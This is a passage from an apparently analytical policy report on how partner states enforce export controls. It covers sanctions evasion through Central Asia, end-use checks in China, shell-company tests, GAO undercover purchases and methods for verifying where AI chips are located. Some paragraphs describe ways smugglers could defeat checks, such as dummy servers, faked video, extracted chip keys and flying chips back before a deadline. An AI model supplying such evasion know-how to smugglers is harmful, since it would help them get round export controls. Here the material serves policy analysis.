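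This is partly because smugglers need ports, banks and freight companies, and countries that have these also tend to have customs services and export laws. A fairer test would compare trading hubs of similar size with different scores. But the list still makes it hard to accept Albright and colleagues' suggestion that a supplier can use a country's score as a first indication of the risk that goods will go on to Russia.

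The more important explanation is probably that a government can enforce one set of controls and ignore another. Of the 18, only Taiwan had committed itself to export controls on Russia similar to the American ones. Kazakh officials could be strict about nuclear material and still have no legal reason to stop a German machine part going to Russia. Singapore is in a similar position on AI chips. It has one of the best-rated control systems in the world and says openly that it does not enforce American controls. A high score is therefore a much better guide to a state's ability to enforce controls than to its willingness.

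### What made governments legislate

Almost two decades after Resolution 1540, only 76 of the 200 countries and territories had export laws that the index counted as comprehensive, and only Morocco had joined them since the 2021 edition. A binding duty without a penalty evidently does not bring quick results. Rich countries generally score higher than poor ones, which fits the view that capacity matters, but they also make more of the controlled goods and have belonged to the supplier groups for longer.

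The offer of nuclear reactors does not seem to have helped much either. The index includes 17 countries that were planning or building their first nuclear power plant, and they average 553 points, slightly below the world average. Twelve have no comprehensive law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Albright and colleagues blame Russia and China, the main suppliers of new reactors, for making little use of the chance to set conditions. The comparison can't show what would happen if every supplier set conditions, but it suggests that buyers of sensitive technology seldom improve their controls unless the sale depends on it.

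They are more confident about threats. They credit the American proposal of 2007 to list "destinations of diversion concern" with making transhipment countries pass laws, so that BIS never had to put the rule into force. They recommend the same approach against countries that let goods through to Russia. The timing of the UAE's law fits this account, but drafting had begun well before the threat. To separate the threat's effect from other influences, a researcher would compare countries that faced it with similar ones that did not. Because the proposal named no country, nobody can reliably sort countries into those two groups.

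A smaller arrangement in the index looks useful for chips. When a German company applies to export nuclear-related goods to the UAE, the German licensing office sends the buyer's declaration to its Emirati counterpart, which checks it before Germany decides. This resembles Cocom's import certificates. The arrangement uses local officials' knowledge of local firms and requires little of the UAE, which does not have to seize anything or prosecute anyone. It would fail if the local office had a reason to vouch for a buyer it doubted.

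### How goods reached Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and most other advanced economies banned the sale of many goods to Russia. Turkey, China, the UAE and the Central Asian states did not join them. The bans came suddenly and covered only some products, which created a large natural experiment in rerouting trade.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for goods rerouted to Russia through its neighbours. They extended the work in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). They concentrate on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so lorries can cross between member countries with few checks.

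The economists' data are monthly exports from January 2017 to December 2023, divided into more than 5,000 product groups. By the end of 2022, EU sanctions at least partly covered 2,182 of these groups. To find out whether the sanctions changed trade, the economists make three comparisons at once: the period before the sanctions with the period after, sanctioned goods with other goods, and the suspected route with the rest of the world.

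Suppose, for example, that after the sanctions, European exports to Kazakhstan rise by 50 per cent for sanctioned goods and 20 per cent for other goods. Growth in Kazakhstan's economy alone would not explain the gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose also that in the rest of the world, exports of the same sanctioned goods rise by 10 per cent and exports of other goods by 5 per cent. That gap of 5 points reflects a worldwide rise in demand for the sanctioned goods, so subtracting it from the 30 leaves 25 points as the estimate of rerouting.

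European and British exports to Russia more than halved. Sanctioned goods fell between 26 and 89 per cent further than other goods, depending on the type, with the steepest fall in industrial goods. In the same period, exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by roughly 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. Those countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports there. Exports of sanctioned and other goods had followed similar paths before the war, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the difference.

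The new routes appeared within two to four months and grew until the end of summer 2022. This gives a rough idea of how quickly traffic shifts to the weakest route, at least for ordinary goods that any freight company can carry.

The extra sales of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours came to about 10 per cent of the drop in direct sales to Russia. Usov called the scale of any circumvention limited in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, an early summary for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where all three economists worked. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* stresses that exports to the region grew far more than local demand could explain, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial. Both descriptions fit the same figures, because a flow can be very large for Kyrgyzstan and still small compared with what Germany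 used to sell to Russia.

The 10 per cent figure is also an average over very different products. For hundreds of product groups, rerouted sales replaced a much larger share of what Russia had lost. AI chips are small, light and valuable, so they might well be among the products worth rerouting. The figure also leaves out goods that reached Russia through Turkey, the UAE or China.

The method probably understates rerouting in another respect, because it counts only the growth in sanctioned goods beyond that in the comparison goods. Many Western companies voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, including goods that no sanction covered, so Russian buyers had the same reason to import those through Kazakhstan. Such trade raises exports of the comparison goods and narrows the measured gap. It was also legal, so an estimate of all rerouted trade would overstate sanctions evasion.

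### Goods that never arrived

About half of the abnormal exports to the three neighbours seem never to have arrived. The economists found this by comparing mirror data, the two countries' records of the same trade. If German exporters report sending Kyrgyzstan goods worth 100 and Kyrgyz customs record only 60 from Germany, goods worth 40 are missing. Normally the importing country reports slightly more than the exporting one, because its figure includes freight and insurance and because customs officers watch imports closely to tax them.

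For Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, recorded imports matched recorded exports well from 2017 to 2021. The ratio of imports to exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion worth of goods recorded as exports were missing from the import records. The gap widened most for sanctioned industrial goods. Since the lorries had to cross Russia, the simplest explanation is that they unloaded there.

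Neutral countries outside the customs union showed a much smaller change, of around 6 per cent. Officials at their borders would normally record whether goods had left Russian territory. A customs union removes that record, so a driver bound for Bishkek could stop in Moscow without leaving an obvious trace.

These goods carried Kazakh or Kyrgyz addresses, but customs officers in those countries never saw them. It would be unfair to blame those governments for not stopping the shipments, although they could have pursued local companies that let their names be used in the paperwork. Singapore makes a similar argument about the Megaspeed servers that it says never entered the country.

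Mirror data miss a good deal. If a machine does arrive in Kazakhstan, the two countries' records agree, and its later journey to Russia may leave no trace because trade inside the customs union is poorly recorded. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan publish no detailed import figures at all. Exporters can also describe a banned machine as a similar permitted one in both countries' records. The economists looked for this among 1,379 product groups closely related to sanctioned ones and found only weak signs of it. A single product group can contain both banned and permitted goods, and some trade in banned goods was lawful for a time because the sanctions let companies complete old contracts.

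Trade data would have larger gaps for AI chips. Customs figures rarely distinguish advanced servers from ordinary ones, and a Chinese customer who rents chips in Malaysia creates no customs record. Trade data can still give a useful warning when a small country's server imports suddenly exceed what its data centres could hold.

### Turkey and the UAE

Rerouting through large economies is much harder to recognise. According to JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*, European and American exports to Kyrgyzstan rose almost sevenfold in 2022 and 2023 compared with the earlier trend, and exports to Kazakhstan rose 1.7 times. But over the first two years of the war, imports of European and American goods grew by $55.5 billion in Turkey and $35.6 billion in the UAE, compared with $10.4 billion in Kazakhstan.

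Only some of that could have gone on to Russia. Turkey and the UAE have large markets of their own and had good reasons to import more in those years, including higher prices. A rise of $35.6 billion in a trading hub may therefore not need the special explanation that a sevenfold rise in a poor country like Kyrgyzstan does. A given amount of diversion is easier to hide in Dubai than in Bishkek, and the same would be true of chips.

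The evidence on Turkey's own sales is stronger. Its exports to Russia recovered within months of the invasion and then passed their pre-war level. Chupilkin and colleagues find that exports of sanctioned dual-use and industrial goods grew more than exports of other goods. China's exports of dual-use goods to Russia followed the same pattern. But the figures do not separate Western goods passing through Turkey or China from goods made there. A Turkish factory that takes over a German competitor's customers is replacing German exports, not diverting them. Such replacement matters less in the chip trade for now, because few suppliers can match the restricted products.

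### Closing the transit route

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the ban to goods that would strengthen Russian industry. Because the ban covered some products before others, it allows another comparison over time.

The excess of sanctioned goods going to the three neighbours began to shrink in March 2023. It shrank for every type of good, but somewhat more for dual-use goods, which the first ban covered. The gap between the two sets of customs records also narrowed for dual-use goods relative to other goods. A clear excess remained at the end of 2023.

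The ban probably explains the additional fall in dual-use goods, but it can't explain the fall in goods that could still legally cross Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that traders were becoming more afraid of secondary sanctions and had noticed that Western officials knew about the missing lorries. Some may also have moved to other routes. Turkish and Chinese goods were easy to get by then, so a decline in shipments on the road to Bishkek doesn't mean that Russian factories received fewer machines.

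The EU could impose the transit ban without Kazakhstan's help because European customs officers can stop lorries from leaving. The American licence requirements of November 2026 for Singapore and Malaysia also act on the supplier first. The evidence from the transit ban therefore supports acting at the source more than relying on enforcing states.

### The threat to banks

In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. Losing access to the American financial system would cost a bank far more than it could earn from a few Russian customers, so it had a strong reason to refuse them even if its government did not object to the trade.

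The study of the Eurasian route cannot show what the threat achieved, because its data end in the month the threat was made. It does show that, even before the threat, rerouting was markedly weaker for sanctioned products usually sold using trade finance, in which a bank guarantees payment or lends money until the goods arrive. Banks may have asked questions that a buyer paying cash could avoid. But these products may also be harder to smuggle for other reasons, such as being bulkier or needing more service from the maker.

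There is little evidence from after the threat, and it does not suggest that the trade stopped for good. *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*, a second-hand account of a report in The Caspian Post, says that flows of "some" high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025. High-priority goods are those that Western governments most want to keep from the Russian military, such as capacitors, transceivers and machine tools. The increase could mean that banks had become less cautious or that traders had found small banks with no American business to lose. Flows may also have dropped sharply in 2024 and only partly recovered, or flows of other items on the list may have declined.

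A good test would track trade in each product, including trade along neighbouring routes, from well before December 2023 to well after it, and check whether trade fell more where buyers depended on exposed banks. Until someone does this, the threat to banks is a plausible way to change traders' behaviour without changing their governments' behaviour, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### Inspections in China

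The clearest jump in cooperation after a change in pressure occurred in China, the target of the chip controls. For more than two years before October 2022, the Chinese government scheduled no American end-use checks. The companies awaiting checks could keep buying many American goods in the meantime, so the delay did them little harm.

BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose reliability it has been unable to confirm. Being on the list does not imply guilt, because checks can fail for many reasons outside the US government's control (Federal Register, 2022). On 7 October 2022, BIS changed its rules so that a company could be moved from this list to the much more restrictive Entity List if a foreign government persistently obstructed checks. A policy memorandum of the same day set deadlines for each step, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. For a company already on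 the Unverified List, the check had to take place within 60 days. A committee from four government departments still had to approve any move to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced that it was simultaneously adding 31 parties to the Unverified List and removing nine that had met the requirements.

The response was quick:

- By early December 2022, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)).
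- Around the end of May 2023, Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, told a Senate committee that his staff had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023)).
- In January 2024, his deputy Kevin Kurland put the total for the policy's first year at over 130 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)).

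All three officials were describing their own agency's success, but favorable presentation can't explain a change from none to more than 130. The pace seems to have slowed after the first months, perhaps because BIS had worked through a backlog.

The pandemic is the most serious rival explanation. China had largely closed its borders during the two years without checks, and it lifted most of its restrictions in December 2022 and January 2023. Reopening would have made visits easier under any policy. Relations had also improved a little after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2022. But Estevez noticed the change before the borders reopened, and the new deadlines gave the ministry a reason to act at that time. The policy probably started the recovery in checks, and the end of travel restrictions helped it grow.

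China could let inspectors in without agreeing with the chip controls. Refusing would have cut Chinese companies off from American suppliers, while a visit did the government little harm beyond some loss of pride. In terms of the enforcement condition, the request was shallow and backed by a penalty that officials could expect on a known date.

Russia did not give way under the same policy, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Chinese officials could see from this that BIS would enforce its deadlines. But the United States was already trying to cut Russia off from technology, so punishing Russian companies took little resolve. China cooperated, so the United States never had to show whether it would do the same to dozens of important Chinese customers of American firms.

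We can't tell from the surge in visits whether less equipment was diverted, because none of the officials' totals shows how many checks found goods missing. Visits can also miss diversion. A company that expects inspectors can have its machines in order that day, and a company that wants to avoid them can order through an affiliate that nobody has listed. Some of the firms visited were also those with the most to gain from a clean result.

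It is also unclear how long the cooperation lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, but gives no separate figure for China. The episode is good evidence that a fixed deadline can get a government to let inspectors in. A deadline should work at least as well in Malaysia or Singapore, where the governments are less hostile to the purpose of the checks, provided that the government wants to protect the company at risk.

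### China and the sanctions on North Korea

China is the enforcing state for UN sanctions on North Korea. The UN has imposed these sanctions since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and China voted for them. Most of North Korea's trade passes through China, so the sanctions can only be as strict as Chinese officials make them. China does not want a nuclear crisis on its border, which could bring war or a larger American military presence. It also does not want the North Korean government to collapse.

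China's effort shifted with the balance between these fears. In 2017, as North Korea tested long-range missiles and the United States threatened military action, China suspended imports of North Korean coal and supported much tougher sanctions. Its recorded imports from North Korea fell steeply the next year. Then Kim Jong Un began meeting foreign leaders, starting with Xi Jinping in March 2018, and the danger of war receded. UN experts later reported that North Korean coal was reaching Chinese waters and that ships were transferring cargo at sea. By the end of 2019, China and Russia were proposing to lift some of the sanctions, and in 2022 they vetoed new ones.

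China had the same border, police and customs service throughout, so a lack of capacity does not explain the change well. American pressure is harder to rule out, because it also peaked in 2017 and eased when talks began. China's own fear of war and its fear of American penalties would have had the same effect, so the sequence of events can't show which mattered more.

China's official trade figures cannot be checked against North Korea's, because North Korea publishes none. Coal moved between ships at night appears in neither country's records, and smugglers had good reason to stop using the official crossings once Chinese officers began to watch them. A steep fall in recorded imports may therefore exaggerate how much trade stopped.

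For years the best independent record came from the UN's Panel of Experts, which investigated violations and named ships, companies and sometimes governments. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia takes part. Fewer reported violations after 2024 could easily mean that fewer people with access were looking for them.

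## Undercover tests, inspections and location checks

In an undercover test, investigators attempt the violation themselves instead of relying on what monitors happen to find, so they know how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, sign a contract or order a server. It is useful to smugglers when nobody can identify its real owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who controls a company. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. In practice, the rule works only if the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

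In *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 working paper that grew into a book in 2014, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask their clients for identity documents. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, but bought nothing. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and, in nearly every version of the email, asked which identity documents the firm required.

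They varied the emails at random, as a drug trial varies the pills:

- The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- A customer who suggested corruption came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government contracts.
- A customer who suggested terrorist financing was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.
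- Other customers mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

Firms asked for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar document, in only about a quarter of their replies. They refused the business in slightly more than a quarter. The other 48 per cent of replies fell short of the rule, including the 22 per cent in which firms asked for no identification at all. Many firms never answered, but probably not out of caution, since more than 90 per cent of them also ignored a harmless question from the researchers about whether they were still in business.

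Firms in rich countries were the worst at checking customers' identities. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a shell company without asking for any identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed analysis of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in rich countries complied less. The United States had done much to spread the rule, yet only ten of the 1,722 American firms in a separate sample asked for certified documents.

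Findley and colleagues conclude that rich governments lacked the will to enforce the rule, since poorer governments enforced it better with less money. That seems right, but the tax havens had also faced years of foreign pressure to reform. The havens' record is fairly good evidence that pressure on a government can change what private firms do.

No firm in the UAE offered a company without asking for identification. Malaysia ranked close behind, and Singapore came around the middle. The emails tested only whether a firm asked for a passport, and a smuggler can hire someone else to own the company on paper and send that person's genuine passport. The UAE's result is therefore consistent with US sanctions since then on many UAE companies.

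The wording of the emails made less difference than one might expect. Firms were about as likely to offer an anonymous company to the apparently corrupt customer as to the baseline one, though less likely to offer one to the apparent terrorist financier. Reminding firms of the rule had almost no effect, nor did mentioning penalties from the FATF. But mentioning the Internal Revenue Service to American firms cut the share offering an anonymous company from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Among firms outside the United States, offering extra money cut the share that asked for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent.

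These firms apparently took a penalty seriously when it came from an authority that could enforce it. A Malaysian chip reseller may likewise worry more about Malaysian tax inspectors than about BIS, although the Entity List gives BIS some power over it.

### What a formal commitment is worth

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of about 5,400 approaches, made in 2020 and 2021. Since the first round, the FATF had revised its standards, and Britain and others had opened public registers of company owners. Even so, the share of approaches that produced an offer of an anonymous company rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share that produced a request for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds covered different firms, so behaviour may not have worsened, but there is no clear improvement. The British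 register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", because nobody verified the entries.

The same paper compares countries' laws in 2010 with how their firms behaved in the first round. Differences in the laws accounted for about 17 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Findley and colleagues call this a relatively strong relationship, but most of the variation is unexplained. The United States was the most important country whose firms did much worse than its laws suggested.

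A formal commitment is therefore only weak evidence of how a country's firms will behave. Governments sign the commitments, but thousands of small firms then decide whether to keep them when doing so means losing a customer. A promise by Singapore or Malaysia about chips would depend in the same way on resellers and data centre operators, even if the ministers were sincere.

### Buying controlled goods under a false name

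The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, bought controlled goods undercover. Its investigators set up a front company with a website and rented mailboxes in the United States. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes twelve cases. The investigators bought goods in ten of them, borrowed military radios in another, and obtained only a price quotation in the last because the oscilloscope they wanted cost more than $7,500.

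The investigators' purchases included a $735 switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon, a $2,766 motion sensor suitable for smart bombs and a $570 used engine computer from an F-16 fighter. The maker of the switch also quoted a price for up to 100 more. The sales were legal because American law restricted exports of the goods but left domestic sales almost unrestricted. Some sellers asked for a signed statement of how the buyer would use the item, and the investigators made one up. The seller of the engine computer searched public records for the fictitious buyer and noticed nothing wrong.

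The investigators then posted dummy versions of several items, including the motion sensor, in plain boxes with false paperwork to a country known for passing on sensitive goods. American customs opened none of the boxes. Foreign police had agreed to receive them and sent them back. American officials were not surprised, since they cannot search every parcel.

The twelve cases do not give a success rate, because the investigators chose the sellers and Kutz reports no failed attempts. The investigators also tested American sellers and the American border, not the controls of any other country. An AI server costs far more than a $735 switch, and its supplier presumably asks more questions. Still, if a smuggler buys chips inside the United States and posts them abroad under a false description, Malaysian or Singaporean officers have no export licence to check the shipment against.

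In a later test, which began in 2020, GAO investigators used five shell companies and forged licences to order radioactive material that can cause permanent injury after several hours of close contact. Two sellers accepted the forgeries and a third order failed because someone spotted the fake, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO recommended that sellers confirm each licence with the authority that issued it. A chip reseller could confirm an export licence or a buyer's approved status in the same way, at little cost and without any action by the host government.

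Similar tests of chip resellers would be easy to design. Researchers would need only email to pose as buyers and ask firms in Singapore or Malaysia to deliver servers to an address in China. American investigators would need the host government's consent to buy servers in either country and ship them, and a leak from that government could warn the firms.

### Six ways to check where a chip is

Undercover tests show whether a safeguard can fail, but BIS cannot use them to check whether a particular server is still in Johor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares checks that could start within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings of each check's effectiveness and the access it needs. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured detection rates. The columns on the host government are inferences from how each check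 works.

| Check | Access needed | Rated effectiveness | What the host must allow | What the host could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Not invasive | Low | Local firms showing their records to outsiders | Access to resellers' records |
| Site visits | Invasive | High | Entry for American officials or private auditors | Visas, entry or surprise visits |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Medium | Live footage leaving the country | Installation or transmission |
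| Guided video tours | Relatively invasive | Medium | Staff filming for a foreign auditor | Filming or transmission |
| Random return requests | Relatively invasive | High | Firms handing chips to an American office | The handover, or a border crossing on the way |
| Timing a chip's replies | Not invasive | High | Chips answering servers abroad | The replies, or timing servers on its territory |

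Document checks are the easiest to arrange but also to defeat. An auditor picks some chips and traces them from the manufacturer to the data centre through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Smugglers can forge papers, and the trail soon becomes hard to follow because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is liable for what a reseller does only if it knows that the reseller means to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to catch American companies and their subsidiaries selling directly to forbidden customers.

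### Visits and video

Site visits get a high rating, but BIS can make few of them. It made 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 25 per country, and these covered every kind of controlled good. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources.

One proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. A host government might be more willing to admit a private auditor than an American official. But if the data centre chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

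Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have sent to a customer over the years, but not how many should be in a particular building today. Only data centres with a pre-approved status have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Without these logs, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small to hold the chips sold to it, but not that a few chips are missing.

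Matching serial numbers is not enough, since American prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. An inspector can switch a machine on and verify the chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. This takes longer, but the key is much harder to fake than a label.

Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, or an employee can carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions. The main risk is faked video, which AI can now generate live. Auditors can make faking harder by asking the employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just read out. They can also use cameras that digitally sign their footage, and place each camera in view of another. None of this helps if the host government forbids sending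 footage from inside a data centre to a foreign agency, which it could justify on security grounds.

Visits and cameras cover only sites that somebody has declared. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared images taken from a distance can reveal the heat of a large undeclared data centre. The host cannot easily block this check, but heat does not show whose chips are inside or what they are doing.

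### Asking for chips back

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners and pick serial numbers at random. The owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine it and send it back.

Small samples can reveal large diversions. Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips in a country have gone to China and cannot come back in time. A request for 20 random chips would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one missing chip. With 60 chips, the chance rises to 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, BIS would have to request about 300 for the same chance.

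Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would barely disturb a data centre, because operators already replace broken chips. In a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so 60 requests to that one site would more than double its replacement work, but they would hardly matter if spread across a whole country. BIS could therefore use returns to estimate how much a country is leaking more cheaply than by auditing each operator.

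The rating may be too high for a method that no export control agency yet uses. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might fly a single chip back before the deadline. Requiring a recognised courier to collect the chip from the declared address would help, if the courier records the address honestly.

The host government could also interfere simply by delaying export permits. If the nearest office able to examine Malaysian chips were in Singapore, a delay could make every honest company miss the deadline. With offices inside Malaysia, the chips would not have to cross the border, but the government could still object to an embassy doing the work of a customs post.

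### Timing a chip's reply

A delay-based check doesn't require anyone to visit the chip. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the question, the chip's distance d from the landmark, in kilometres, satisfies

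d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2

because the signal has to travel there and back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km.

How much a fast reply proves depends on where the landmark is. The Chinese island of Hainan is over 1,900 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds is not in China. But parts of Yunnan province are less than 1,000 km from Bangkok, so a chip that replies to a Bangkok landmark within 10 milliseconds could still be in China. Only a reply within about 8 milliseconds would rule that out.

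The formula gives only a maximum distance. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Johor could take 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. From that reply alone, inspectors could conclude only that the chip was within 3,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes southern China. To narrow the range, they would have to repeat the measurement, keep the fastest reply and use landmarks close to the data centre.

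A smuggler can easily delay a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making a distant chip look close is harder, though a fast private line can do it if inspectors estimate distance from typical internet speeds. Calculating the maximum possible distance from the speed of light is safer. A radio signal through air covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which is less than the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

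The smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer near the landmark, or to take control of the landmark itself. Ansari argues that because nobody can make the hardware used for such checks tamper-proof, it should reliably show signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do.

The method also doesn't work on chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they have to be switched on and connected to respond. Some legitimate operators may isolate their servers from the internet for security. BIS would have to decide in advance whether to treat a failure to respond as a violation or as a reason for a visit.

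Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they give neither its error in kilometres nor its false-alarm rate. They rate it highly mainly because of the physics and its low cost. Writing the software would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A trial in working data centres, with some chips deliberately moved, would give a better measure of how often the method fails.

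This check requires less from the host government than any other in the table. Malaysia could refuse to host landmarks, but a server in Singapore would cover Johor. Malaysia could also order operators to block the signals, but BIS would notice the missing replies at once and could withhold further chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has been developing location software on this principle for its Blackwell chips, using its own servers as landmarks. It originally let data centres choose whether to use the software. The location feature appears to be part of Fleet Intelligence, a product MIT Technology Review questioned Nvidia about in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

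At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress that week. The requirement leaves much of the checking to the seller, as Japan and Norway did before the Toshiba Machine affair.

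The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips sold abroad and to tell the government if they suspect that any have reached forbidden users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill at that point, as they have done every year for half a century.

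The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on some customers weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but not the claim that it is untested at scale.

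The bill's effect would depend on which kind of location check the Commerce Department required. As drafted, it allows facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements alone would give BIS little more than it has now. If the department required signals, BIS could check many chips in Malaysia without asking the Malaysian government for anything.

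### Who is using the chip

A chip's location does not show who is using it, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider checks on users. Before a sale, the exporter can search company records for hidden Chinese owners. After the sale, an auditor can examine how much computing power a cloud provider has rented out and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald rate both checks as medium in effectiveness. No export control agency uses these audits yet.

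A data centre's power use and network traffic may help the auditor detect AI training. According to Ansari, software that analyses these signals has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work. Even a perfect result would show that someone was training a model but would not identify the customer.

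The host government can protect the provider's customer records with privacy or banking-style secrecy laws, or it can require the provider to disclose them. To detect physical diversion, the United States can increasingly work around an unwilling host by having chips report their location. To detect misuse through remote access, it still needs either a host law that requires disclosure or a provider willing to disclose its records to get more chips.

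## What the chip agreements and rules ask of partner states

To find out who is renting chips in Abu Dhabi or Johor, the United States can impose a duty on the companies involved or get the host government to accept one. Nearly all the specific duties written down since 2024 fall on companies. Governments have mostly made general promises to prevent diversion. In its rule of 19 November 2026, the United States threatens governments that "tolerate evasion", a phrase open to wide interpretation.

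### The UAE's first assurances

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, so the deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and compliance with trade rules. Despite the name, the parties were Microsoft and G42, though the American and Emirati governments were consulted. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft would have to act against it. Microsoft would have a lot to lose from a scandal, but also from accusing a company in which it held shares and whose board included its own president.

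The two governments made their own arrangement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. According to the Commerce Department's summary, the UAE committed to bringing its national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. This is the UAE government's clearest commitment on chips. The summary included no deadline and no penalty for noncompliance.

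When the US approved actual chip sales, it again placed the conditions on the buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements.

### Licence-free chips for named users

BIS went further on 10 July 2026 and dropped the licence altogether for some recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* names them:

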